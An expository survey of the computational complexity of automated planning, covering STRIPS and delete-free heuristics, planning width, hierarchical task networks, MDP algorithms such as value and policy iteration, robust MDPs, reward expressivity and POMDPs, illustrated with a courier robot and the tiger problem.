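*A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* reports that deciding whether a plan exists is NP-complete if the plan may contain only polynomially many actions. The plan is then a short certificate that a program can check by carrying out the actions one by one. This result requires the limit to be polynomial in the length of the description. If the limit is instead a number in the input, the problem is PSPACE-complete again, because ten digits can allow billions of actions.

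Planning also becomes easier if actions delete nothing. Facts then only accumulate, so no plan needs more actions than there are facts. If all preconditions are also positive, no action can block another. A planner can then apply every applicable action until nothing new becomes true and check whether the goal holds, all in polynomial time.

Allowing negative preconditions makes planning hard again, even when no action deletes anything. Bylander encodes a 3-SAT formula with two actions for each variable, one that marks it true and one that marks it false, each allowed only if the other has not been used. Further actions mark a clause as satisfied once one of its literals is true. Finding a plan then means finding a satisfying assignment, so plan existence is NP-complete. Tan and Grastien (2026), in *Inapproximability of STRIPS Planning*, used the same encoding to study planners that maximize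 the number of goal facts achieved rather than requiring all of them. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time planner can guarantee more than 7/8 of the maximum achievable number.

Finding a *shortest* plan is NP-hard even when all preconditions are positive and actions delete nothing. When each action has no preconditions and adds at most three facts, finding the fewest actions that reach the goal resembles choosing the fewest products that together have every feature a consumer wants.

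The blocks world shows the same contrast between finding some plan and finding a shortest one. Blocks stand in stacks on a table, and the agent moves one block at a time from the top of a stack to the table or to the top of another stack. With ten blocks, Bylander's encoding has 110 facts and 900 actions. A plan is always easy to find, because the agent can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. It can save moves by leaving alone any block that is already in its final position, provided every block beneath it is too. If the goal fixes the position of every block, each remaining block has to move at least once in any plan and moves at most twice in this one, so this plan is at most twice as long as the shortest.

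Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard because blocks can obstruct one another. Suppose A is on C and B is on D, and the goal is A on D and B on C. Each block is on the other's destination, so one has to go to the table first, and the plan takes three moves. When a large problem contains many overlapping obstructions like this, the planner must find the fewest blocks it can put on the table to clear them all.

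### The delete-free problem as a guide to search

Most real problems do have actions that delete facts, but planners can use the delete-free version to estimate how far a state is from the goal. They ignore all delete lists, solve the easier problem approximately and explore the states with the lowest estimates first. *Parallel Lifted Planning via Semi-Naive Datalog Evaluation* (2026) describes three such estimates. Two of them start by giving every fact a cost. A fact that is already true costs 0. Any other fact *p* costs

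*c*(*p*) = min over actions *a* that add *p* of [1 + Σ *c*(*q*)],

where the sum runs over the preconditions *q* of *a*. This gives the additive heuristic. The max heuristic replaces the sum with the highest cost among the preconditions. At the start of the courier task, the costs are:

| Fact | Cheapest action | Cost with sum | Cost with maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in A | Move from B | 1 | 1 |
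| Robot in C | Move from B | 1 | 1 |
| Robot holds parcel | Pick up in A | 1 + (1 + 0) = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Parcel in C | Put down in C | 1 + (1 + 2) = 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

The third estimate, the FF heuristic, works backwards from the goal to extract a delete-free plan and counts its distinct actions. Here the plan has four actions: move from B to A, pick up the parcel, move from B to C and put the parcel down. This is one fewer than in the real plan because, without deletions, the robot is still in B after moving to A and does not have to go back.

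Suppose two parcels are in A and the robot can carry both at once. The additive heuristic counts the walking twice and gives 8, although 7 actions are enough. The FF heuristic counts shared actions once and gives 6. The max heuristic never overestimates, so a planner that must return a shortest plan can use it, but its estimates are often far too low. The shortest delete-free plan would give a better estimate than any of these, but finding it is NP-hard, and a planner needs an estimate for every state it considers.

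None of these estimates includes the extra actions needed after a move in the wrong direction. The FF heuristic gives 4 whether the robot first moves left to A, which is correct, or right to C, although the goal is really four actions away from A and six from C. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2026) points out that search can take exponentially long even with a more accurate heuristic that is wrong only by a small constant.

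### Measuring difficulty by a parameter

Many planning problems are easy in practice, although the general problem is PSPACE-complete. One explanation is that their difficulty depends on some number that stays small. In 2012 Nir Lipovetzky and Hector Geffner proposed such a number, called width, and a search method that exploits it. The method is a breadth-first search that discards a state unless it makes some set of at most *k* facts true together for the first time in the search. With 30 facts and *k* = 2, there are 465 such sets, so the search keeps at most 465 of about a billion possible states. If the problem's width is at most *k*, the search finds a shortest plan, and for any fixed *k* it takes polynomial time. Blocks-world problems whose goal is a single fact, such as "A is on B", have width at most 2.

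Finding the width is much harder. Song, Umboh and colleagues, in *Computing Planning Width*, proved that deciding whether it is at most *k* is PSPACE-complete when *k* is part of the input. For any fixed *k* the problem is coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Nguyen then showed that it is NP-hard even to distinguish width 1 from a width proportional to the number of facts, and that being given the only shortest plan does not help. These results matter mainly to someone who wants a guarantee before the search begins, because a planner can otherwise try *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on until it finds a plan.

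Drexler and colleagues limit search in another way. For each type of problem, a language model writes a set of rules that say what to do next, and an automatic check confirms that the rules always terminate. Most rules must work whichever matching object they pick. A "choose" rule marks a decision where only one of the candidates has to work, such as which box to push in the warehouse puzzle Sokoban, and the planner backtracks if a choice fails. If a run contains at most *k* such decisions with at most *B* candidates each, there are at most *Bᵏ* sequences to try, and the planner needs only polynomial memory. It solved 1,709 of 1,890 test problems, more than three leading planners did. But rules of this kind produce only plans of polynomial length, so they cannot solve every instance of the Towers of Hanoi, whose plans are exponentially long, or every instance of Sokoban unless NP = PSPACE.

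### Unknown starts, uncertain effects and endless objects

In conformant planning, the agent does not know the initial state and receives no observations, so a single sequence of actions must work from every possible start. If the courier could be in any of the three rooms, and moving left in A has no effect, then moving left twice always leaves it in A. In general, conformant planning is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. Bylander's halving procedure still works, but each midpoint is now a set of states, which takes 2ⁿ bits to record. For plans of polynomial length, the complexity is much lower but is still thought to be above NP, because a program has to find a plan and then check it against every possible start.

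Actions may also have several possible effects. For example, a door might lock as the robot approaches, forcing it to take the lift. If the agent sees the result of each action, it needs a rule for what to do in each state rather than a fixed sequence. To find a rule that is certain to reach the goal, a planner can work backwards from the goal states. It marks these as solved, then repeatedly marks every state where some action leads only to solved states, until nothing changes. This takes time polynomial in the number of states, and so exponential in the length of a STRIPS description. The problem is EXPTIME-complete and resembles finding a winning strategy in chess, with the environment as the opponent. If the agent cannot see the results, the problem becomes conformant planning, which is EXPSPACE-complete.

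Function symbols make planning undecidable. A symbol such as "next" can name infinitely many objects, such as *next*(1) and *next*(*next*(1)), so the encoding of a Turing machine no longer has to limit the length of the tape. A planner that always gave the right answer could therefore solve the halting problem. Bylander credits David Chapman with the first proof that planning is undecidable, for a planner called TWEAK, and reports a later proof that planning is undecidable only when there are infinitely many objects.

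### Hierarchical task networks

People often plan by breaking a large task into smaller ones. A hierarchical task network (HTN) has actions and compound tasks, and each compound task has one or more methods for replacing it with smaller tasks. "Deliver the parcel" might become "fetch the parcel" followed by "go to C", and "go to C" might become either "take the corridor" or "take the lift". The planner must replace compound tasks until only actions remain, then find an order for the actions that satisfies the network's constraints and can be carried out. A method may reintroduce the task it replaces, so the process can go on indefinitely.

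| Restriction on the network | Complexity of plan existence |
|---|---|
| No ordering constraints | PSPACE-complete |
| All tasks in a fixed order | EXPTIME-complete |
| No task can lead back to itself | NEXPTIME-complete |
| None | Undecidable |

The proof of undecidability uses context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for building words by replacing symbols with strings of symbols. No program can decide, for every pair of grammars, whether they have a word in common. Methods work like grammar rules, so one compound task can generate the words of one grammar and another task those of the other, with an action for each letter. Preconditions make the two tasks alternate, with the second matching each letter the first produces, so a plan exists exactly when the grammars share a word.

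This construction needs tasks that are ordered internally but free to interleave. If all tasks have a fixed order, the letters of the two words cannot alternate. If the tasks have no order, only the number of times each letter occurs matters. Lauer, Zhang and colleagues proved in *I Always Told My Mom That Order Is Overrated* that this unordered case is in PSPACE, so it is no harder than STRIPS, although it can express sets of plans that STRIPS cannot. In *Symmetries and Other Variations of “End-Recursive” HTN Problems*, Tang and Bercher (2026) found relaxations of the usual restrictions that leave the complexity unchanged separately but make planning undecidable when combined.

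Even without compound tasks, ordering constraints can be hard to satisfy. Brand, Ganian and colleagues (2024), in *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, studied networks made of separate chains of actions, where the number of reachable states stays below a fixed limit. A program can record its position in each chain, but ten chains of ten actions already allow 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, combinations of positions. For any fixed number of chains, the running time is polynomial, but its exponent grows with the number of chains. Under a standard assumption, no algorithm can avoid this growth.

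A better parameter is the smallest number *k* of tasks such that every ordering constraint involves at least one of them. A program can try every order of those *k* tasks and fit the others around them. The running time is some function of *k* multiplied by a fixed polynomial, so a large network is manageable as long as *k* is small. Brand and colleagues extended the result to networks with compound tasks, provided that the number of these tasks, the number and size of their possible replacements and the depth of the hierarchy all stay small.

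## Planning when actions have uncertain results

Sometimes no rule for choosing actions is certain to reach the goal. If a door sticks half the time, a robot that keeps pushing will almost surely get through, but no number of attempts guarantees it. A Markov decision process (MDP) does not require a guarantee. It assigns a probability to each possible result of an action and a reward to each step, and the agent looks for the rule, or policy, with the highest expected total reward. An MDP assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in; hidden states require a different model.

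### The Bellman equation

An MDP consists of

- a finite set of states;
- a finite set of actions for each state;
- transition probabilities, where P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
- a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier, so at least one optimal policy assigns a single action to each state.

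With a discount factor γ, a reward that arrives *t* steps from now is worth γᵗ times its amount. If γ = 0.9 and rewards are at most 10 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100, even if the process never ends. The expected total is the same for an agent that does not discount but whose process has a 10 per cent chance of stopping after every step.

The optimal value *V*(*s*) is the highest expected total the agent can obtain from state *s*. Optimal values satisfy the Bellman equation,

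*V*(*s*) = max over actions *a* of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*)],

where the sum runs over all states *s′*. Any action that attains the maximum is optimal.

Suppose the courier robot is holding the parcel in front of a sticky door, with the recipient on the other side. Pushing the door succeeds with probability *p* and pays 10 at once. After a failure the robot is still at the door and can push again. It can also take a detour, which always works and pays 10 one step later. With a discount of 0.9, the detour is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If *x* is the value of pushing until the door opens, then

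*x* = 10*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*)*x*, so *x* = 10*p* / (0.1 + 0.9*p*).

This exceeds 9 when *p* is above 9/19, or about 0.47. The robot has no reason to push a few times and then give up, because a failure returns it to the same state with the same prospects.

At *p* = 0.48, pushing is worth 9.02 and the detour is worth 9, even though pushing takes 2.08 attempts on average and the detour always takes two steps. Discounting makes the robot slightly favour an uncertain delivery time, because delivering one step earlier than the detour adds 1 to the value (10 instead of 9), while delivering one step later subtracts only 0.9 (8.1 instead of 9).

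### Computing an optimal policy

The standard methods date from the 1950s and 1960. According to Ye's *MS&E310 Lecture Note #10*, Lloyd Shapley and Richard Bellman developed value iteration in the 1950s, Ronald Howard published policy iteration in 1960, and three others formulated the planning problem as a linear program that same year.

Value iteration starts by setting every value to zero and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. With *p* = 0.5, the robot's calculation at the door goes as follows:

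| Round | Value of pushing | Value of the detour | Value of being at the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 + 0.45 × 5 = 7.25 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 + 0.45 × 9 = 9.05 | 9 | 9.05 |
| 4 | 5 + 0.45 × 9.05 = 9.07 | 9 | 9.07 |

The values approach 9.09. After two rounds the detour looks better, because the calculation does not yet include enough later attempts at the door. In any MDP, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, the error halves at least every seven rounds, but at γ = 0.999 halving it can take almost 700 rounds. Each additional 9 in γ multiplies the number of rounds by about ten, so the running time can be exponential in the number of digits in γ.

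Policy iteration starts with any policy and computes its exact values by solving a system of linear equations. It then switches each state to the action that is best under those values, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. If the robot starts with the detour, being at the door is worth 9. Pushing once and then taking the detour would be worth 5 + 0.45 × 9 = 9.05, so the policy switches to pushing. Being at the door is now worth 9.09 and the detour is still worth 9, so the policy stays the same and the method stops.

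A linear program minimises or maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear inequalities. For an MDP, it has one variable per state and one inequality per action in each state. The robot's program is to minimise *v*₁ + *v*₂, where *v*₁ is the value at the door and *v*₂ the value halfway along the detour, subject to

*v*₁ ≥ 5 + 0.45*v*₁, *v*₁ ≥ 0.9*v*₂ and *v*₂ ≥ 10.

Numbers that satisfy all the inequalities are never below the optimal values, so the smallest such numbers, *v*₂ = 10 and *v*₁ = 9.09, are the optimal values.

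Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time, which puts planning in explicitly described MDPs in P. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved that the problem is also P-complete. P-completeness is defined using reductions that need only logarithmic memory, because nearly every problem in P would be complete under polynomial-time reductions. The result suggests that parallel computing cannot dramatically speed up MDP planning, although it can when every action has a single predictable result.

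### The digits of the discount factor

The ellipsoid method performs more arithmetic operations when the numbers in its input have more digits. An algorithm for MDPs is strongly polynomial if the number of arithmetic operations and comparisons it performs is bounded by a polynomial in the number of states and actions, regardless of the probabilities, rewards and discount factor. Its intermediate numbers must also stay reasonably short, because otherwise it could do a long computation in a few operations on enormous numbers.

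Yinyu Ye found the first such algorithm for MDPs with a fixed discount. The method in *A New Complexity Result on Solving the Markov Decision Problem* (2002) needs on the order of

*n*⁴ (log 1/(1 − γ) + log *n*)

operations, where *n* measures the size of the problem. For *n* = 1,000, raising the discount from 0.9 to 0.999999 only slightly more than doubles this figure. But the figure keeps growing as the discount gains digits, so the algorithm is not strongly polynomial when the discount is part of the input.

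Ye later proved in *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial* that two much older methods, Howard's policy iteration and the simplex method with George Dantzig's rule, are also strongly polynomial at a fixed discount. At each step, the simplex method with Dantzig's rule makes only the switch with the largest improvement across all states, then recomputes the values. The simplex result was surprising because Dantzig's rule takes exponentially many steps on some other linear programs. Ye's bounds for both methods grow roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), so they are much more sensitive to the discount than the bound for his earlier algorithm.

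For deterministic MDPs, in which each action has one predictable result, this sensitivity to the discount disappears under Dantzig's rule. Post and Ye (2012), in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes*, proved a strongly polynomial bound that holds for every discount. It was not known whether Howard's method has a similar bound until Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, showed that it can take exponentially many rounds, even with at most two actions per state. Earlier exponential examples relied on random transitions.

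Their construction is another binary counter, like the row of switches that took a billion actions to turn on. The actions chosen in certain states represent the digits of a number. Some rewards make it attractive to change a digit from 0 to 1 only when all the lower digits are 1. Others make the gain from this change larger than the loss from resetting the lower digits. Policy iteration therefore passes through every number in order. This does not contradict the bounds for a fixed discount, because the discount here depends on the number of states, *N*, and differs from 1 by less than 1/4ᴺ.

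Zhong and Ye call the gap between the two methods a "price" of algorithmic anarchy. Howard's rule changes the actions in many states at once, using values computed for the old policy, whereas Dantzig's rule recomputes the values after every change. Even with whole-number rewards from 0 to 88, the number of rounds grows faster than any polynomial, though no longer exponentially. However, Zhong and Ye proved that Howard's method is strongly polynomial when the rewards are small whole numbers and the agent maximises its long-run average reward instead of a discounted total.

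Policy iteration usually works very well in practice, but it is slow on some inputs. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, proved that a little noise in the rewards removes the slow cases for some variants of the method on deterministic two-player games. They also cite a 2023 result that rules out the same guarantee for policy iteration on MDPs with random transitions, where some inputs remain slow on average after the noise. Graur, Sidford and Tu (2026), in *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, obtained faster strongly polynomial algorithms by first computing approximate values and then using them to find the exact optimum.

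### Robust MDPs

An agent rarely knows its transition probabilities exactly. In a robust MDP, it knows only a set of possible values and maximises its worst-case expected reward. Suppose the courier knows that *p* is between 0.4 and 0.6. If it assumed the midpoint, it would push the door, for a value of 9.09. In the worst case, *p* is 0.4 and pushing is worth only 8.70, so a robust agent takes the detour.

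Researchers usually assume that the worst case can vary separately for each state and action. The agent can then alternate between finding the worst case for its current policy and improving the policy. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L_∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proved that this method is strongly polynomial when the discount is fixed and each probability may deviate from an estimate by at most a given amount.

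In *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Zhong and Ye (2026) extended the result to several other ways of measuring the deviation. They also showed how to turn any robust MDP whose uncertainty sets are defined by linear inequalities into a single linear program. At a fixed discount, this program has polynomial size, and building it takes a strongly polynomial number of operations. Conversely, they proved that every linear program can be turned into such a robust MDP. A strongly polynomial algorithm for all these robust MDPs would therefore also solve linear programming in strongly polynomial time, which was still an open problem when they wrote.

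### Linear programming after November 2026

Nimrod Megiddo introduced the idea of a strongly polynomial algorithm in 1983, and Stephen Smale included the question of whether one exists for linear programs in his 1998 list of great open problems. In October 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) still described the question as open. On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm that solves it. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that the algorithm uses no randomness and that key parts of the proof have been verified in the proof-checking language Lean.

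The numbers of variables and inequalities in an MDP's linear program depend only on the numbers of states and actions, and the discount appears only in the coefficients. A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs therefore finds an optimal policy in a number of operations that does not depend on the discount, even with random transitions. It also settles the question for Zhong and Ye's robust MDPs at a fixed discount, since their linear program is quick to build.

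In practice this changes little for most planners. The discount was already the only number in the problem whose size affected the running time of Ye's first algorithm, and it did so only logarithmically. The new result also does not make policy iteration faster. The exponential examples still hold for that method, but the new algorithm shows that the problem can be solved in fewer steps.

OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture on the same day. The solutions that satisfy a linear program's inequalities form a polyhedron, and the simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches an optimum. In 1957, Warren Hirsch asked whether a polyhedron with *n* faces in *d* dimensions always has a path of at most *n* − *d* edges between any two corners. A cube has six faces and its opposite corners are three edges apart, so it meets this bound exactly. Francisco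 Santos found a counterexample in 2010 that exceeded the bound by about five per cent, but a larger polynomial bound remained possible. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that no polynomial bound exists, and also lists a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player stochastic games with perfect information.

On some polyhedra, even the shortest route along the edges is too long for the traditional simplex method to run in polynomial time, whatever rule it uses to choose edges. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, thinks this has little practical relevance. The smallest polyhedron in the construction has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, and working implementations do not stay exactly on the corners. They often change the inequalities slightly, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that a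 simplex method with such changes runs in polynomial time.

Short paths also exist for methods that may cross the interior of the polyhedron. Natura (2026) proved that a polynomial number of steps is enough to connect any two corners if each step may follow any of a larger set of directions, called circuits. But the proof does not give an efficient way to choose the steps.

The polyhedra of MDPs have short paths, so the disproof does not affect simplex methods for them. An MDP's linear program has an equivalent form whose variables are the expected discounted numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state. Each corner corresponds to a policy that gives one action per state, and following an edge changes the action in one state. Changing the action in each state at most once is enough to turn any policy into an optimal one, so a path of at most *N* edges always exists. Some such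 path never lowers the value, because if a policy is not optimal, switching to the optimal policy's action in some state improves it. A simplex method can still be slow on an MDP because its rule may not find this short path.

### When the states are too many to list

All these algorithms take a list of states as input, but rules such as "if the door is wet, pushing it works with probability 0.5" can also describe an MDP succinctly. The linear program can then be exponentially longer than the description.

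Michael Littman proved in 1997 that planning in succinctly described MDPs is EXPTIME-complete, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. We can again treat chance as an opponent, because a policy that reaches the goal by a deadline with probability 1 must work for every possible result. If the agent has only polynomially many steps to act, the problem is PSPACE-complete. A program can then solve it in polynomial space by examining the possible futures one at a time.

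Sparse sampling chooses an action only for the current state, so the agent doesn't need to list every state. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002) introduced the method in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*. They assume that the agent has a simulator. For each action, the agent simulates a fixed number of next states, then does the same from each of those, down to a fixed depth. It then works back to the current state, averaging the simulated results for each action and choosing the best action at each state.

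The number of simulations does not depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with depth. With two actions and ten samples of each, every level multiplies the number of simulated states by 20. At a discount of 0.5, rewards more than four steps away make up less than a tenth of the maximum total, so a depth of four, which takes about 170,000 simulations, may be enough. At a discount of 0.9, the same threshold requires 22 levels and more than 10²⁸ simulations. Kearns and colleagues proved that no planner that knows the MDP only through a simulator can avoid some exponential growth of this kind.

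For a fixed discount, accuracy and number of actions, the number of simulations does not depend on the number of states in the MDP. A large number of states alone therefore does not make approximate planning intractable. This is compatible with Littman's theorem, because his hard cases involve rewards that still matter after exponentially many steps.

### Goals that a reward can express

These algorithms all take a reward as given. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis that any goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal.

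In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues (2021) fixed an environment's states and asked whether a reward based on them could express a given task. A task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. They found tasks of each kind that no such reward can express. They also gave polynomial-time algorithms that construct a suitable reward or determine that none exists.

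In one example, which resembles a traffic rule, the courier goes back and forth through two corridors and should keep to the same side in both. Left-left and right-right are acceptable, while left-right and right-left are not. Suppose some reward makes both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones, and that left-left is at least as good as right-right. If left-left is strictly better, then by the same argument as for the short paths between policies, switching one corridor of right-right to left gives a policy at least as good as right-right. But that policy is unacceptable. If left-left and right-right are equally good, both sides are optimal in each corridor, so every mixture is also optimal, including the two unacceptable policies. Both cases contradict the assumption that the reward makes the acceptable policies better.

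If the robot's state also records which side it used last, a reward for using that side again expresses the rule. A designer can often make a goal expressible by adding variables to the state, but each one can double the number of states.

Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, gave exact conditions. An agent's preferences between lotteries over histories correspond to a discounted sum of rewards exactly when they satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Let *t*·A stand for a step *t* followed by A. The fifth axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between

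- *t*·A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise B;
- *t*·B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise A.

The courier robot's choice at the door illustrates this. Let A be delivery now, let *t* be a step of waiting, and let B be *t*·A, which is delivery one step later. Under the first lottery, the parcel certainly arrives one step later. Under the second, it arrives now with probability 9/19 and two steps later with probability 10/19. If delivery now is worth 10 and the discount is 0.9 per step, both lotteries are worth 9, so 9/19 is the probability at which the robot is indifferent between pushing the door and taking the detour.

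A courier that only wants to deliver the parcel within ten steps violates the fifth axiom, because a one-step delay makes no difference to an early delivery but makes a delivery on the tenth step miss the deadline. Including a clock in the state solves this problem. Similarly, for the investor who maximises the expected square root of her total income, the state can record her total so far, and the reward at each step can be the increase in the square root of that total.

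Some goals violate the earlier axioms even if more information is added to the state. Suppose a courier should make as many deliveries as possible while keeping its probability of a collision at or below 1 per cent. It prefers a plan with one delivery and no risk to a plan with ten deliveries and a 2 per cent risk, because the second plan exceeds the limit. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the courier carries out its plan or stays parked. The riskier plan's overall risk falls to 1 per cent, which is allowed, so the courier prefers that plan. This reversal violates the independence axiom, so no reward function can reproduce it.

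## Planning when the agent cannot see the full state

A robot often does not know which state it is in, because its sensors are noisy and two corridors can look alike. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) has the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards of an MDP, but the agent cannot see the current state. After each action it receives only an observation, whose probability depends on the action and the resulting state.

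An agent that reacts only to its latest observation does the same thing in every place that looks the same and can get stuck in a loop. To do better, it must use what it remembers, but a table with an action for every possible history would be far too large to build.

### The belief state

The agent can replace its history with a belief state, which is a probability distribution *b* over the states it might be in. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, write O(*s′*, *a*, *o*) for the probability of observation *o* when action *a* has led to state *s′*. After taking action *a* and observing *o*, the agent computes

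*b′*(*s′*) = O(*s′*, *a*, *o*) Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*) / Pr(*o* | *b*, *a*),

where the sum runs over all states *s* and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In their example, four squares stand in a row and the third is the goal. The agent can see only whether it is on the goal. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. It moves east twice without seeing the goal:

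| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Goal | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| After one move east | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After two moves east | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The agent is now probably on square 4, because from square 2 the second move would most likely have taken it to the goal.

The agent needs to remember only its belief state. Given the probabilities of the current states, the rest of the history does not affect the probability of any future observation or the expected reward of any action, whatever the agent does next. The agent can therefore treat its beliefs as the states of a new MDP, in which action *a* has the expected reward Σ *b*(*s*) *r*(*s*, *a*). An optimal policy for this belief MDP is also optimal for the POMDP. The reduction relies on one agent receiving all the observations, since teammates who observe different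 things have no shared belief state.

### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the value of information with an agent facing two closed doors. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and a reward is behind the other. The agent gains 10 for opening the door with the reward and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which carries a penalty of 1 and correctly indicates the tiger's side 85 per cent of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the problem starts again.

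If the first report places the tiger on the left, the agent believes this with probability 0.85. Opening the right-hand door is then worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, so it is better to listen again. If the second report agrees, the belief rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and opening is worth about +6.7. If it disagrees, the two reports cancel out and the belief returns to 0.5. The belief therefore depends only on how many more reports have favoured one side than the other. The table compares policies that open a door as soon as this lead reaches a given number:

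| Lead | Belief | Value of opening | Average number of reports | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 1 | −3.75 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 | 4.2 | 0.98 |

Waiting for a lead of three makes each opening safer, but the agent opens fewer doors and earns less per step. Kaelbling and colleagues found that a lead of two is also optimal in their discounted version, which goes on forever. If listening is only 65 per cent accurate, the agent should wait for a lead of five.

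The best action also depends on how many steps are left. On the last step, the agent should open a door if it believes with probability at least 0.9 that the tiger is behind the other one. At exactly 0.9, opening and listening are both worth −1. With two steps left, the agent can never gain by opening a door first, because the tiger would then move and the agent could do nothing better on its last step than listen.

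### Why the value function is piecewise linear

Let *b* be the probability that the tiger is on the left. On the last step, listening is worth −1, opening the right-hand door is worth 110*b* − 100 and opening the left-hand door is worth 10 − 110*b*. Each value is a straight line in *b*, and the optimal value at any belief is the highest of the three.

With more steps left, a plan is a policy tree, which gives a first action and, for each possible observation, another tree to follow. Suppose a tree is worth *v* if the tiger is on the left and *w* if it is on the right. At belief *b* it is worth *bv* + (1 − *b*)*w*, which is again a straight line. The optimal value at each belief is the highest of finitely many such lines, so it is piecewise linear and convex. In the tiger problem it is lowest in the middle, where the agent is most uncertain. With more than two states, the lines become planes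 or their higher-dimensional equivalents.

The number of trees grows very quickly with the number of steps. Each tree starts with one of A actions and continues, after each of O possible observations, with a tree for the remaining steps. If there are *N* trees for the remaining steps, there are A × *N*ᴼ trees in total. The tiger problem has 3 trees with one step left, 27 with two, 2,187 with three and 14,348,907 with four. Most trees are not the best at any belief, and a planner can use linear programs to find and discard them. In the tiger problem with two steps left, this leaves only five of the 27 trees. Kaelbling and colleagues designed an algorithm that avoids generating most of the useless trees, but it still became impractical at around fifteen states and fifteen observations.

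### Finite horizons

In the same 1987 paper that proved planning in MDPs P-complete, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that planning in POMDPs is PSPACE-complete if the number of steps is at most the length of the input. This holds even though the input lists every state. Polynomial memory is enough because a program can examine the possible histories one at a time, as it can for succinctly described MDPs that last only polynomially many steps.

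One can show that the problem is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE by turning a statement such as "there is an *x* such that for every *y* there is a *z* such that …" into a POMDP. The statement ends with a list of conditions, as in 3-SAT.

1. Chance picks one condition at random and hides it from the agent.
2. The variables come up in order. The agent chooses the value of each "there is" variable. A fair coin determines each "for every" variable, and the agent sees the result.
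3. The hidden state keeps track of the picked condition and whether the values so far satisfy it. The agent receives a reward of 1 at the end if they do.

If the statement is true, the agent can satisfy every condition by responding to the coin tosses, so its expected reward is 1. If the statement is false, every policy leaves some condition unsatisfied after some sequence of tosses. Chance may have chosen that condition, so the expected reward is below 1. The chosen condition must stay hidden because an agent that could see it would have to satisfy only that condition.

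If the formula has no "for every" variables, the agent observes nothing useful and the construction encodes ordinary 3-SAT. Planning without any observations is NP-complete for such horizons, since a fixed sequence of actions is a short certificate.

The two cases in this proof can be extremely close. With 50 conditions and 20 coin tosses, a policy for a false statement might fail only once in about 52 million runs. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) points out that the original proof therefore rules out only extremely accurate approximations. It cites later work showing that the problem remains PSPACE-hard even when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the planner may miss the optimal value by a fixed amount.

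Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that some optimal policies have no polynomial-length description unless PSPACE equals a class only slightly above NP, an equality most theorists doubt.

### Infinite horizons

Planning can become undecidable if the number of steps has no limit. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved this in 2003 using probabilistic automata. A probabilistic automaton has finitely many states and reads a string one letter at a time, and each letter determines the probabilities of moving between states. No program can decide, for every such automaton and threshold, whether the automaton accepts some string with a probability above the threshold. This is because a string can spell out every step of a computation, and an automaton can use randomness to check numbers too large for its finite memory.

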